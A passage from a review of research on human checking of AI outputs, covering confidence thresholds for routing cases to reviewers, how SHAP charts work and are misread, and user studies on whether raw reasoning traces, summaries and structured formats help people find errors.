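Confident errors do more harm. If operators accepted right and wrong outputs at the rates for the high-confidence loans, they would catch about two of the ten errors in the same 100 outputs marked 90% sure, and overrule about 11 of the 90 correct ones. This would leave 19 wrong decisions, compared with ten if they had accepted everything. Experienced operators would surely do better than people who had never approved a loan, but the example shows that a quick human check of confident outputs can add more errors than it removes.

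### Sending low-confidence cases to people

An organisation can save its operators that quick look by accepting confident outputs automatically and sending only the others to a person. Chatrath and colleagues give a formula for the result:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases the system accepts automatically, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of the remaining cases that end up right after human review.

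Suppose an AI is right on 80% of all cases, and a confidence threshold lets 70% of cases through without review, of which the AI gets 85% right. If reviewers get 90% of the rest right, reliability is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 86.5%. If they get only 60% right, it falls to 77.5%, below the AI's 80% alone. The AI would have been right on about 68% of the cases it sent to reviewers, so review helps only if the reviewers do better than that.

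The READY method finds the cheapest threshold that reaches a required reliability. Chatrath and colleagues tried it on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, however, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

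Chatrath and colleagues required each threshold to reach 81% on the first half of the cases, as a safety margin. If they had picked cases for review at random, either system would have needed review for about 48% of cases to reach that level, according to the formula. Using GPT-5.4's stated confidence reduced the share of cases needing review by about nine percentage points, and using Sonnet 5's reduced it by about 19. These estimates are rough because they apply each system's overall accuracy to both halves of the data. They suggest that an organisation choosing between two AI systems should test how well each one's confidence identifies its own errors, since accuracy scores may not reveal a difference this large.

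Even with routing, reviewers can't catch confident errors, because those cases are never sent to them. The READY results also depend on an assumed review success rate of 90%, since no clinicians reviewed the cases in this test. At every threshold, each system was right on less than 90% of the cases it accepted, so no mix of accepted and reviewed cases could reach a target above 90%. Chatrath and colleagues note that the cases sent to people may be harder than average, and they propose reporting the lowest review success rate at which each threshold would still qualify.

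For comparison, participants in the loan study decided only about half of the low-confidence loans correctly. Clinicians should do much better on audits in their own field, but 90% is high for cases selected because they are difficult. An organisation that wants to rely on routing would need to measure its own reviewers' accuracy on such cases, with the explanations and time per case they would have at work.

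## How SHAP works and what experiments on SHAP displays found

A reviewer who receives a low-confidence case still has to work out what might be wrong with it, and a SHAP chart at least shows which inputs moved the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method takes the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output over many cases, then divides that difference among the inputs.

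The rule for dividing the gap is older than machine learning. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share out what a group of players earns together when some contribute more than others. In SHAP the players are the inputs and the earnings are the model's output. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i. The term f(S) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change in that output when input i is added. The factorials weight each group by how often exactly those inputs come before i when the inputs are added in random order. An input's share is therefore the average change it makes over all possible orders.

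### A case with two inputs

Suppose a fraud model uses two inputs: a delivery address the customer has never used (A) and a payment made at 2 a.m. (B). Its score is 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.60 with both. The inputs can be added in two orders, A then B or B then A.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
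| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The address gets 0.30 and the hour gets 0.20. Added to the starting score of 0.10, known as the base value, they make 0.60. Lundberg and Lee write this additive form as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … 

where φ₀ is the base value and each z is 1 if the model knows that input and 0 if it doesn't. With both inputs known, the equation matches the model's score. With only the address known, it gives 0.40, although the model's score is 0.30.

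The mismatch comes from an interaction between the inputs. The address alone adds 0.20 and the hour alone adds 0.10, which would bring the score to 0.40. The other 0.20 appears only when the two occur together. SHAP gives half of it to each input, so the chart shows bars of 0.30 and 0.20 but doesn't show that part of each bar depends on the other input. A second model with no interaction might score 0.40 with the address alone and 0.30 with the hour alone, and its chart for this payment would look exactly the same.

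This can change a decision. Suppose the analyst knows that the customer moved house last month and wants to discount the address. Subtracting the address bar from the score leaves 0.30, which is correct for the second model. But the first model would score the payment 0.20 on the hour alone. If the bank blocks payments above 0.25, an analyst who uses the first model and trusts the subtraction would block a payment that a score of 0.20 would have allowed.

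### What the mathematics leaves open

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution does not fall if a change to the model increases that input's contribution or leaves it the same, whatever the other inputs are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to score the model when some inputs are missing, and that this choice has consequences. The proof therefore does not make a SHAP chart the only correct one for a case.

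Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap with values from other cases. For example, a bank's model might score payments by address alone, with an average score of 0.10 and a score of 0.50 for any payment to a new address. New addresses and new devices always appear together in the bank's data, but the model ignores the device. If the software replaces the missing address with addresses drawn from all payments, the address gets the full 0.40 above the average and the device gets nothing. If it draws only from payments with the same kind of device, knowing the device is as good as knowing the address, so each gets 0.20. An analyst would see one reason for concern on the first chart and two on the second.

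Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second approach and offer the first as a simplification. Exact calculation is also slow because it needs a score for every possible group of inputs, and 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Software therefore often estimates the values from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts that work for one type of model, such as decision trees.

### What a reader has to do with each plot

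In a waterfall plot, each bar begins where the last one ended. For the two-input payment, the plot starts at the base value of 0.10, the address raises the score to 0.40 and the hour raises it to 0.60. Colour and direction show whether an input raised or lowered the score. The reader has to check each sign, compare the lengths and remember that the bars start from an average.

People easily forget the baseline. If the software calculates it from all payments, the average score might be 0.10, and the bars for a payment scored 0.60 add up to +0.50. If it uses only payments the model has already held, the average might be 0.70, and the bars for the same payment add up to −0.10. The first chart contains mostly reasons for suspicion, and the second may contain mostly reasons for reassurance. Both are correct, but the first shows why the payment scored higher than a typical payment, and the second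 shows why it scored lower than a typical held one.

A force plot puts the same numbers on a single line. Segments for inputs that raise the score extend from the left, those for inputs that lower it extend from the right, and the two groups meet at the output. This uses less screen space, but segments that start at different points are harder to compare, and small ones may have no room for a label.

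A summary plot covers many cases at once. Each row is an input, and each dot in the row is a case. The dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the input's value was high or low. A manager could use the plot to learn that new addresses usually raise scores. It is little help with a single held payment, because the analyst would have to find that payment's dot in every row.

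Readers can also misread the units. For some models, the software reports SHAP values in log-odds. Effects add up on this scale, but equal bars can represent different changes in probability. A bar of +1 raises a 10% probability to about 23% and a 50% probability to about 73%.

### Common misreadings

The bars describe the model, but people often read them as statements about the world. A long bar for the address means only that the model's score depends on the address, not that moving house causes fraud or that someone who knows the customer would find the new address suspicious.

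Readers may also assume that the input with the longest bar is the best one to change. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, give the example of a person whose predicted risk of a heart attack depends most on cholesterol. That person may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. Because the inputs interact, a small drop in blood pressure combined with more exercise might lower the prediction more easily. Xuan and colleagues suggest adding a counterfactual that shows this easier change. A counterfactual shown without the chart can also mislead, by making blood pressure and exercise look like the main factors. Even together, the two explanations describe only the model, so they don't show whether exercise would protect this person.

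People may also generalise from one case. Xuan and colleagues imagine a chart showing glucose as the largest factor in one patient's diabetes risk, with a disclaimer that this need not hold for other patients. They doubt that disclaimers can solve the problem, because every explanation leaves out so much that listing it all would overwhelm the reader. They propose adding a second explanation for the operator to read, but they have not tested this on users and acknowledge that complicated pairs of explanations may increase cognitive load.

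The most dangerous misreading for someone checking outputs is to take a tidy SHAP chart as a sign that the output is right. If a fraud model gives a genuine payment an 87% chance of being fraudulent, the chart will still account for the full 87%.

Technical training does not prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about SHAP and another explanation tool. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts displayed. Operators usually know less about models than data scientists do, although they may know far more about the cases.

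### Earlier attempts to measure and reduce load

According to Bo and colleagues, researchers usually measure the load of an explanation by the number of inputs it shows and the complexity of its curves, and they most often reduce load by showing fewer inputs. Abdul and colleagues (2020) developed a more refined method called COGAM for models in which each input has its own curve and the curves add up to the prediction. As Bo and colleagues describe it, COGAM counts the visual chunks a reader has to take in from each line chart, then balances this count against accuracy by smoothing some curves and replacing others with a single number per input.

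Designers can optimise a count like this before they recruit any users. It suits SHAP charts less well, because each bar is already about as simple as a graphic can be, and the difficulty often comes from what the bars leave out. In the two-input case, the models with and without an interaction produce the same two bars, but an analyst who wants to discount the address has a much harder problem with the model that has the interaction. Removing small bars to save effort can also remove a fact the analyst needs. For example, a chart of the top three inputs would omit nine years of clean history if the model gave it only slight weight.

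In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) tested different types of explanation with 271 prospective physicians in a COVID-19 scenario. The type of explanation strongly affected their cognitive load, their performance and the time they took. Local explanations, which concern a single case, ranked highest for mental efficiency, a measure of performance relative to mental effort. This favours waterfall and force plots over summary plots for an operator deciding one case. But the study compared broad types of explanation, so it doesn't test SHAP against a screen without an explanation.

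### Visible weights and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of the older studies, directly tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its errors. Across four online experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplied each input by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight, but everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices.

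In this model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the apartment's value for that feature and the average. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom. If the average apartment had 1.5 bathrooms (an invented figure), the SHAP value for an apartment with three would be 350,000 × (3 − 1.5), or $525,000. A SHAP chart shows the result of this arithmetic, which participants in these experiments had to do themselves.

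In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a two-input model with its weights displayed were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

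To test error detection, the experiment ended with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it counted bathrooms without comparing them with bedrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. Results were less consistent for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights estimated its price less accurately, but they did not clearly stay closer to the model's prediction.

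Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload caused people who were focused on the weights to overlook the strange layout. The last two experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those shown the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note marked the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

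Overload is only inferred from people's estimates. The note would also have helped someone who noticed the bathrooms but found "$350,000 each" a convincing reason for the high price. Under either explanation, one line of text marking a case as unusual helped people more than the model's weights did. This supports warning operators about unusual cases as well as showing them the model's confidence, because a model can be very confident about a case unlike any it has seen.

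### SHAP charts for checking alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested SHAP itself on a task much like the fraud analyst's. Participants saw cases that a model had classified as positive and decided which were false alarms. With or without a SHAP chart, they saw the case details, the model's confidence and its average confidence, so the comparison isolates what the chart adds to a confidence flag.

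In the first experiment, 102 students in a machine-learning course judged whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. The model used five inputs. Students judged each of ten cases first without a chart and then with one. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it.

Many experiments that find no effect are too small to detect one. Weerts and colleagues therefore also tested whether the two accuracy rates were practically equal, and ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more in either direction. The design may still have understated the chart's value, since students had committed to an answer before they saw it. Overall accuracy would also stay the same if the chart helped students catch more false alarms but made them dismiss just as many real ones.

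Students also rated their mental effort about the same with a chart (4.81 on a nine-point scale) as without one (4.74). They worked through five cases with charts and five different cases without. Weerts and colleagues then left out two of the cases with charts because students had found them significantly less demanding than the other three. Those two cases may have been easy in themselves, but if the charts made them easy, leaving them out hid a benefit.

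The second experiment used 13 inputs, enough to strain working memory, so the charts had a better chance of saving effort. The 57 participants, mostly graduate and doctoral students, judged whether school pupils would pass mathematics. Each participant saw one set of cases with charts and another without, and the sets were swapped between the two groups. The charts again had no clear effect on accuracy or effort, but the result was much less precise than in the first experiment. A chart could plausibly have done anything from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by about 2.6.

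The SHAP charts did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants with a chart mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with two of the 20 without one. Charts drew attention to inputs with large SHAP values that people otherwise ignored, and Weerts and colleagues found no case in which a chart made people ignore something they would have considered without it.

The students' written reflections on the first experiment suggest why this extra attention did not improve decisions. The students relied most on the details of the case, then on the model's confidence. When a bar contradicted their intuition, they typically adjusted the confidence up or down to compensate. One group decided a probability was too low because the chart showed a capital gain pulling it down, which made no sense to them. This is the same mental subtraction that fails in the two-input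 case when inputs interact. The students wrote their reflections afterward, so these accounts may not match what they did at the time.

### Newer experiments on format and task

More recent work gives less reason for pessimism about load. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a simulated machine to produce a soft-boiled egg. Software recommended the starting settings using Bayesian optimisation, which tries some settings, builds a model of the results and uses it to choose what to try next. The recommendations were slightly wrong, and participants had up to five attempts to correct them. They cooked three eggs with the recommendation alone, then three with an added explanation of which settings to change. A third of participants saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as a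 short text. The bar chart resembles a SHAP chart, but it doesn't show Shapley values.

Participants succeeded with 29% of the eggs without an explanation and 54% with one. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, average mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 out of 100 and effort fell from 64.3 to 57.7. The overall workload score did not change significantly, perhaps partly because of how it was calculated. Participants rated their own performance 17 points higher with explanations. If the overall score included this increase as extra load, it would have cancelled most of the combined fall of about 20 points in mental demand, effort and frustration.

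The design favoured the explanations. The eggs without an explanation always came first, so some of the improvement could be practice, although each egg needed different settings. The explanations also identified the controls to adjust, which revealed part of the solution. Chakraborty and colleagues report no evidence of overreliance, but every explanation was truthful, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would follow a misleading one.

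The egg study presented the same advice as a bar chart, rules or text, and workload and success did not clearly differ between them. Herm compared explanations that answer different questions and found that the type of explanation mattered a great deal. The two results are compatible if content matters more than appearance.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared a list of weights, as in the apartment experiments, with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that the reader follows from branch to branch. The two explanations differ in content as well as appearance. The 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, then tried to flip its classification by changing a single attribute. Another 300 people, almost half of those recruited, failed a simple comprehension check after a tutorial and could not take part, so the results describe people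 who were better at reading the displays.

Whether rules or weights worked better depended on the data. With the explanation on screen, participants correctly predicted the AI's mushroom classifications 79% of the time using rules and 66% using weights. For wine, they did better with weights when working from memory, at 72% compared with 64% for rules. Weights also helped them more in flipping the wine classification, with a success rate of 44% compared with 27% for rules. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the mushroom result partly to nonlinear relationships, which rules can capture but weights can't.

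Doubling the number of weights from three to six, or adding a level to the tree, made no significant difference. But in the apartment experiments, people who saw eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. Readers may be able to use six weights but not eight, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish a threshold.

Interviews with 24 students suggest that people don't use all the weights, which may be another reason why the number of weights mattered so little. Some students did approximate sums with only the largest effects. Others ignored the numbers and went by whether each attribute counted for or against a classification. Such shortcuts work when the large effects all point the same way. One student found it hard to decide when the total was close to the boundary between the two classes. These borderline cases are also the ones a confidence threshold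 is most likely to send to a person.

CoXAM, the computer model of a reader that Bin Rawshan and colleagues built from these interviews, can be used to estimate roughly how long these tasks take. It assumes one second to read a number and two seconds for each mental calculation. A reader who multiplies each of six weights by its value would need 24 seconds, not counting the time to add the results. Reading six SHAP bars, which already include the multiplication, would take about six seconds. These assumptions are coarse, and the study did not ask participants to rate their workload.

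### Load and error detection

The number of bars is probably not the main source of load in the range most charts use. Eight weights caused trouble in one study, but going from three to six did not in another, and people limit the load by skipping the small ones. In the egg study, changing the format but not the content made no clear difference. The task and the case seem to make a larger difference. Participants who could often predict an AI's output struggled to change it with the same explanation. In the census experiment, adding a chart barely changed the average effort rating, but some cases with a chart took much less effort than others. Designers may therefore reduce an operator's load more by choosing what the operator has to work out than by cutting a chart from ten bars to six.

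The evidence that SHAP helps people find errors is weak. Weerts and colleagues ran the most direct test and found no useful gain in accuracy, and Cau and Spano's loan study found no clear advantage for a SHAP chart. Being able to predict a model's output doesn't show that someone can find its errors, because they could predict a wrong output without recognizing that it is wrong. The evidence that explanations improve how people feel about a system is stronger. Participants in the egg study said they understood the recommendations better and trusted the system more when they had an explanation. Bo and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, with many studies finding more satisfaction and trust and many failing to find better understanding.

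A SHAP chart should be most useful to someone who knows a relevant fact that the model doesn't, such as the reason for a new address. Students judging census records knew few such facts. Clinicians and fraud analysts know many more, so trials with them are a fairer test of whether the chart helps people catch mistakes.

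## Experiments on reasoning traces: effort and finding errors

Operators can check some claims in a reasoning trace against the case file, which they can rarely do with the bars of a SHAP chart. But the text they see on the screen is often not the trace itself.

### Raw traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

A raw trace is everything the model wrote before its answer, including false starts and repeated checks. A trace summary is a shorter account of that text, rewritten for readers. A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer, for example when an analyst asks a chatbot why it recommended a block.

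Most of the well-known chatbots show summaries of their reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists what seven providers displayed as of March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries in their apps, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed raw traces. Developers who built their own screens could also get raw traces from Anthropic, but only summaries from OpenAI and Google and no reasoning from xAI. A bank that built its review screen on GPT-5 therefore could not have shown its analysts the raw trace.

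Raw traces can be too long to read for every case. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that averages more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on mathematics questions. That is very roughly 10,000 words, or about 40 minutes of reading. A summary saves most of this time, but it may leave out the step where the model went wrong.

### Why careful reading can still mislead

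Even a complete raw trace may not show a reader what determined the answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, cite experiments from the same year in which language models sometimes performed better after training on traces with wrong steps, as long as the final answers were right. They also trained four small models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. Models trained on verifiably correct traces were among the least accurate, along with models trained on deliberately wrong ones. Evidently, a model can learn to give right answers without steps that support them.

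These results concern training and don't prove that any particular trace is misleading, but they suggest how an analyst could go wrong. She might confirm every claim in a trace and conclude that the model recommended a block for those reasons, when the recommendation actually depended on something the trace never mentions, such as the customer's surname. As Fok and Weld argue, this does little harm if the confirmed facts are enough to settle the case. It matters more if the facts are only suggestive, or if she uses the trace to predict how the model will treat the next customer.

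Readers also struggle to tell which steps are important. Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Bogdan and colleagues that a few steps, such as those that set up a plan or change the approach, disproportionately influence the final answer. When Lim and colleagues asked people which step led most directly to the answer, the replies varied widely. Agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, even though the traces had only about four steps each.

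### How much effort readers report

Bhambri and colleagues also asked people to rate traces. They showed each type of trace to a separate group of 25 people recruited online. Each person read five questions, each with an answer and a trace. The raw traces came from DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, which were under 100 words, and the post-hoc explanations. A program produced the verifiably correct traces by extracting the relevant facts from the passage. Higher ratings mean more demand and frustration in the first two rows, and stronger agreement in the other two.

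| Rating | Raw trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Verified-correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| "No major gaps" | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |

Participants found raw traces much harder to read than anything else. The paper reports significance tests only for raw against verified-correct traces, where the differences in mental demand, effort and frustration were all clear. The gap between raw traces and summaries is nearly as large for mental demand and larger for frustration, but the paper reports no test for it. Bhambri and colleagues describe the verified-correct traces as the easiest to follow, yet participants rated summaries lower on effort (2.39 against 2.86) and frustration.

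The reporting is careless in places. The paper gives its sample as 100 people in some passages and 125 in another, although its four groups of 25 make 100. It also reports fractional ratings as medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings must be a whole number, so they are probably averages.

Participants in this study didn't have to find errors, so it doesn't show that people check an answer better with a summary. They rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the raw traces, although a summary of under 100 words has to leave out most of a long trace. They were probably judging how smoothly the text read, since they couldn't see what was missing.

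Felder and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide each DeepSeek R1 trace into phases, such as a first solution and its verification, and to summarise each phase. Readers started from the summaries and could click through to the original lines. Each of the 18 participants read three traces, one as raw text and one in each of two versions of this display. The median NASA-TLX workload was 12.5 out of 100 when the phases appeared as blocks, compared with 20.5 for raw text. The timeline version scored 15, which was not clearly different from raw text.

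The lighter workload didn't clearly save time, perhaps because participants spent some of their time clicking and exploring. It also didn't help them judge the answers, but there was almost no room for improvement, since 17 of the 18 participants judged the answer correctly with raw text. With the two displays, 17 and 16 did. One of the problems asked how many hair clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Participants could work that out themselves and ignore the trace.

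Users complained more strongly about a harder trace. Before designing a tool for checking traces, Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the mistakes in an example trace and their causes. Three complained that it was too long or had no summary. Four couldn't connect conclusions to the statements supporting them, because the model had corrected itself, branched off or changed earlier steps. These comments come from a small survey about one trace, so they can't show how common overload is. They fit cognitive load theory, because each time the model revises a claim, the reader has to work out which later steps still depend on it.

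### Finding planted errors in short traces

Lim and colleagues tested directly whether people could find errors. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering, and its text appeared in six formats. The researchers planted a single error in some of the texts. Each of the 50 participants in this task saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and had to name the faulty step or say there was none.

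| Format | Chosen as favourite | Located the error | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Step-by-step text with an agreement score | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

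The format that people liked best, a plan followed by its solution, was one of the worst for locating errors. In the survey afterwards, 13 of the 50 participants picked ordered subproblems as the best format for locating errors, more than picked any other. That format was actually second best, and it produced the most false alarms.

Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the percentages are based on few decisions. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit two and five mistakes in 26 decisions each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in locating errors is less likely to be due to chance, because 95.5% and 57.1% would fit 21 out of 22 and 12 out of 21.

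It is less certain that structure caused the difference. Two of the formats were ordinary step-by-step text, but one also came with a score for how often GPT-5 had reached the same answer in five attempts. The share of errors people located was 22 percentage points lower with that format than with the other. The score alone seems unlikely to have caused this gap. GPT-5 wrote each format from a different prompt, so the wording and level of detail also varied, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge.

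The traces averaged about four steps, so the study compares ways of organising short texts and doesn't test the effect of length. Participants must have read steps from GPT-5's visible reply rather than its raw reasoning, because OpenAI gives developers only a summary of that reasoning. Steps in a visible reply are closer to an explanation written for readers.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, controlled the content more tightly by showing the same worked solutions to school mathematics problems in four formats. Each solution had four to seven steps. One group of students read plain text. The others used interactive versions that put the problem beside the solution, listed its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. One of these versions showed the text a step at a time, one looked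 like computer code, and one was a diagram with arrows between quantities.

The 125 students each checked ten solutions. They identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text, compared with 79.3% for stepwise text, 80.1% for code and 85.2% for the diagram. All three improvements were statistically significant. Average time per solution fell from 64.7 seconds with plain text to 57.9 with the diagram, but no two formats differed significantly in time.

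Nine of the ten solutions each student judged were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten would have been right 90% of the time. That is higher than the diagram group's 85.6% accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The result for naming the faulty step is better evidence, because rejecting every solution doesn't help a student locate the error. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment barely tested false alarms. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

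Plain text did best in the study by Lim and colleagues and worst in the one by Zhou and colleagues. Both results can be right, because the researchers changed different things. Zhou and colleagues arranged the same steps so that readers could compare them with the problem more easily. Some of Lim and colleagues' formats added a plan or a general template, which gave readers more text to check without making the arithmetic in each step easier to verify.

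### Longer steps that readers can check on their own

Schröppel also tested user-centred traces, which are made of self-contained steps, with users. Each step gives its goal, the facts it relies on and its result, and the reader can click to highlight the earlier steps it depends on. Each participant checked four solutions to school mathematics problems and could send the model a correction. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters generated the solutions. Two of the four were wrong, and the errors were made by the model rather than inserted for the study.

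The 37 people with user-centred traces rated them higher than the 43 people with ordinary traces rated theirs, both for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43). However, they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the ordinary group and the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant, but there was no sign that user-centred traces improved accuracy.

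More worryingly, only 13 of the 37 people with user-centred traces (35%) recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces (56%). These counts come from Schröppel's calculation of how often corrections worked, which was possible only for people who had recognised a mistake. The groups are small, so the gap may be chance, and the two prompts may have led the model to make different mistakes. But a designer who relied on the usefulness ratings would have expected more people to recognise mistakes with the user-centred traces.

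The user-centred traces were also about three times as long, partly because of formatting tags that readers didn't see. Schröppel suggests the extra length may have cancelled the benefits of clearer steps. The study can't confirm this because it didn't test a short version of the clear steps or measure cognitive load.

### Marking suspect steps in long traces

Another approach is to leave a long trace as it is and point the reader to the steps most likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and identifies the earlier sentences each claim depends on. It searches the web for evidence on factual claims and uses a logic solver to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The reader sees suspect steps in red, with lines to the later steps they may have affected.

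Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 13 traces with 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 were checkable. On average it flagged 80% of the errors in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5, when simply asked to judge each sentence, flagged 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right.

A trace in this test had about 90 checkable sentences. Suppose ten of them are wrong. At the average rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, eight of them real errors, while GPT-5 alone would flag about 15 and catch six or seven errors. With ReasonDiag, the reader would catch one or two more errors but have about 11 more sentences to check. That could be worthwhile for a serious case, and 26 sentences are far fewer than 90. But a reader who checks only the flagged sentences would miss two errors, and one who finds that most flags are false may stop checking them.

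When the tool wrongly flagged an early step, it often flagged the steps that depended on it too. These knock-on flags made up 44% of the false flags. The links can help here, because a reader who sees that the early step is correct can dismiss many of the later flags.

The tool can also help readers notice when a trace drops a caveat, which is easy to miss. In one trace, DeepSeek R1 gave statistics about a 1977 baseball season and marked them as uncertain. Later steps repeated them as fact, without new evidence. A user doing a doctoral project in machine learning noticed the change by following the links backwards. A summary that kept only the later version would have hidden the uncertainty.

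In another trace, a mathematics student followed the links from a wrong answer back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. The same trace contained mistakes that the model had corrected. An operator who rejects an output at the first step marked red could therefore reject a right answer, and needs to check whether the mistake affected the final answer.

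Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps more than plain text, but nobody in these sessions did the same task with plain text. One participant said that finding the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning, and another said that too many crossing lines made it impossible to tell which steps were connected.

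### Length, structure, repetition and correctness

A raw trace can be hard to use because it is long, badly organised or repetitive, or because some of its steps are wrong. Most of these studies changed several of those factors at once.

| Comparison | What changed besides the intended difference | Effect on finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace and summary (Bhambri and colleagues) | Length, repetition, order and wording | Not measured |
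| Raw text and summaries with links (Felder and colleagues) | Layout and the amount visible at first | Almost no errors in judging answers in any version |
| Plain text and other formats (Lim and colleagues) | Wording and level of detail | Plain text did best |
| Plain text and interactive versions (Zhou and colleagues) | Colours, a list of key numbers and controls | Interactive versions did better |
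| Ordinary and user-centred traces (Schröppel) | Length, layout and possibly the model's mistakes | No clear difference |

The effect of structure is the closest to being isolated, because the experiment by Zhou and colleagues tightly controlled content. But it introduced the layout, colours and list of numbers together. The three interactive versions didn't clearly differ in their results, so the features they shared may have mattered more than the diagram or the code. A designer could try these shared features on an ordinary text trace before building diagrams.

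The experiments have not separated the effect of a trace's length from the effects of its other features. Summaries are both shorter and tidier than raw traces, and either difference may make them easier to read. The experiments that planted errors used solutions of about four to seven steps, so they can't show whether a reader who finds 95% of the errors in a four-step text would find only half that share in a hundred-step text.

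The evidence on repetition consists mostly of complaints, although many raw traces contain a lot of it. In the study by Felder and colleagues, checking and refining the solution took up 65% of the steps for the hair-clip problem and 88% for a simple question about the dates of a medieval war. Deleting these steps might save readers time, but it could also remove clues to errors. One experienced user in the ReasonDiag survey looked for errors in the repetitive passages, because repetition can be a sign that the model is struggling.

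Researchers who planted errors did vary correctness in a controlled way, since they could compare each faulty text with its sound original. They used this comparison to score readers, not to test whether a wrong step makes a trace more tiring to follow. The verified-correct traces that people found so easy don't show whether it does either, because a program built them from only the relevant facts, without the detours of a raw trace.

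To separate the causes, researchers would need to test several versions of a long trace with a known error: one with the repeated checks deleted, one with the same sentences under headings, and one cut to half its length with the error left in. They would also need to include many traces without errors, as readers would see at work, to tell whether readers were checking better or were just more suspicious.

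## Experiments on reasoning traces: trust, length and tone

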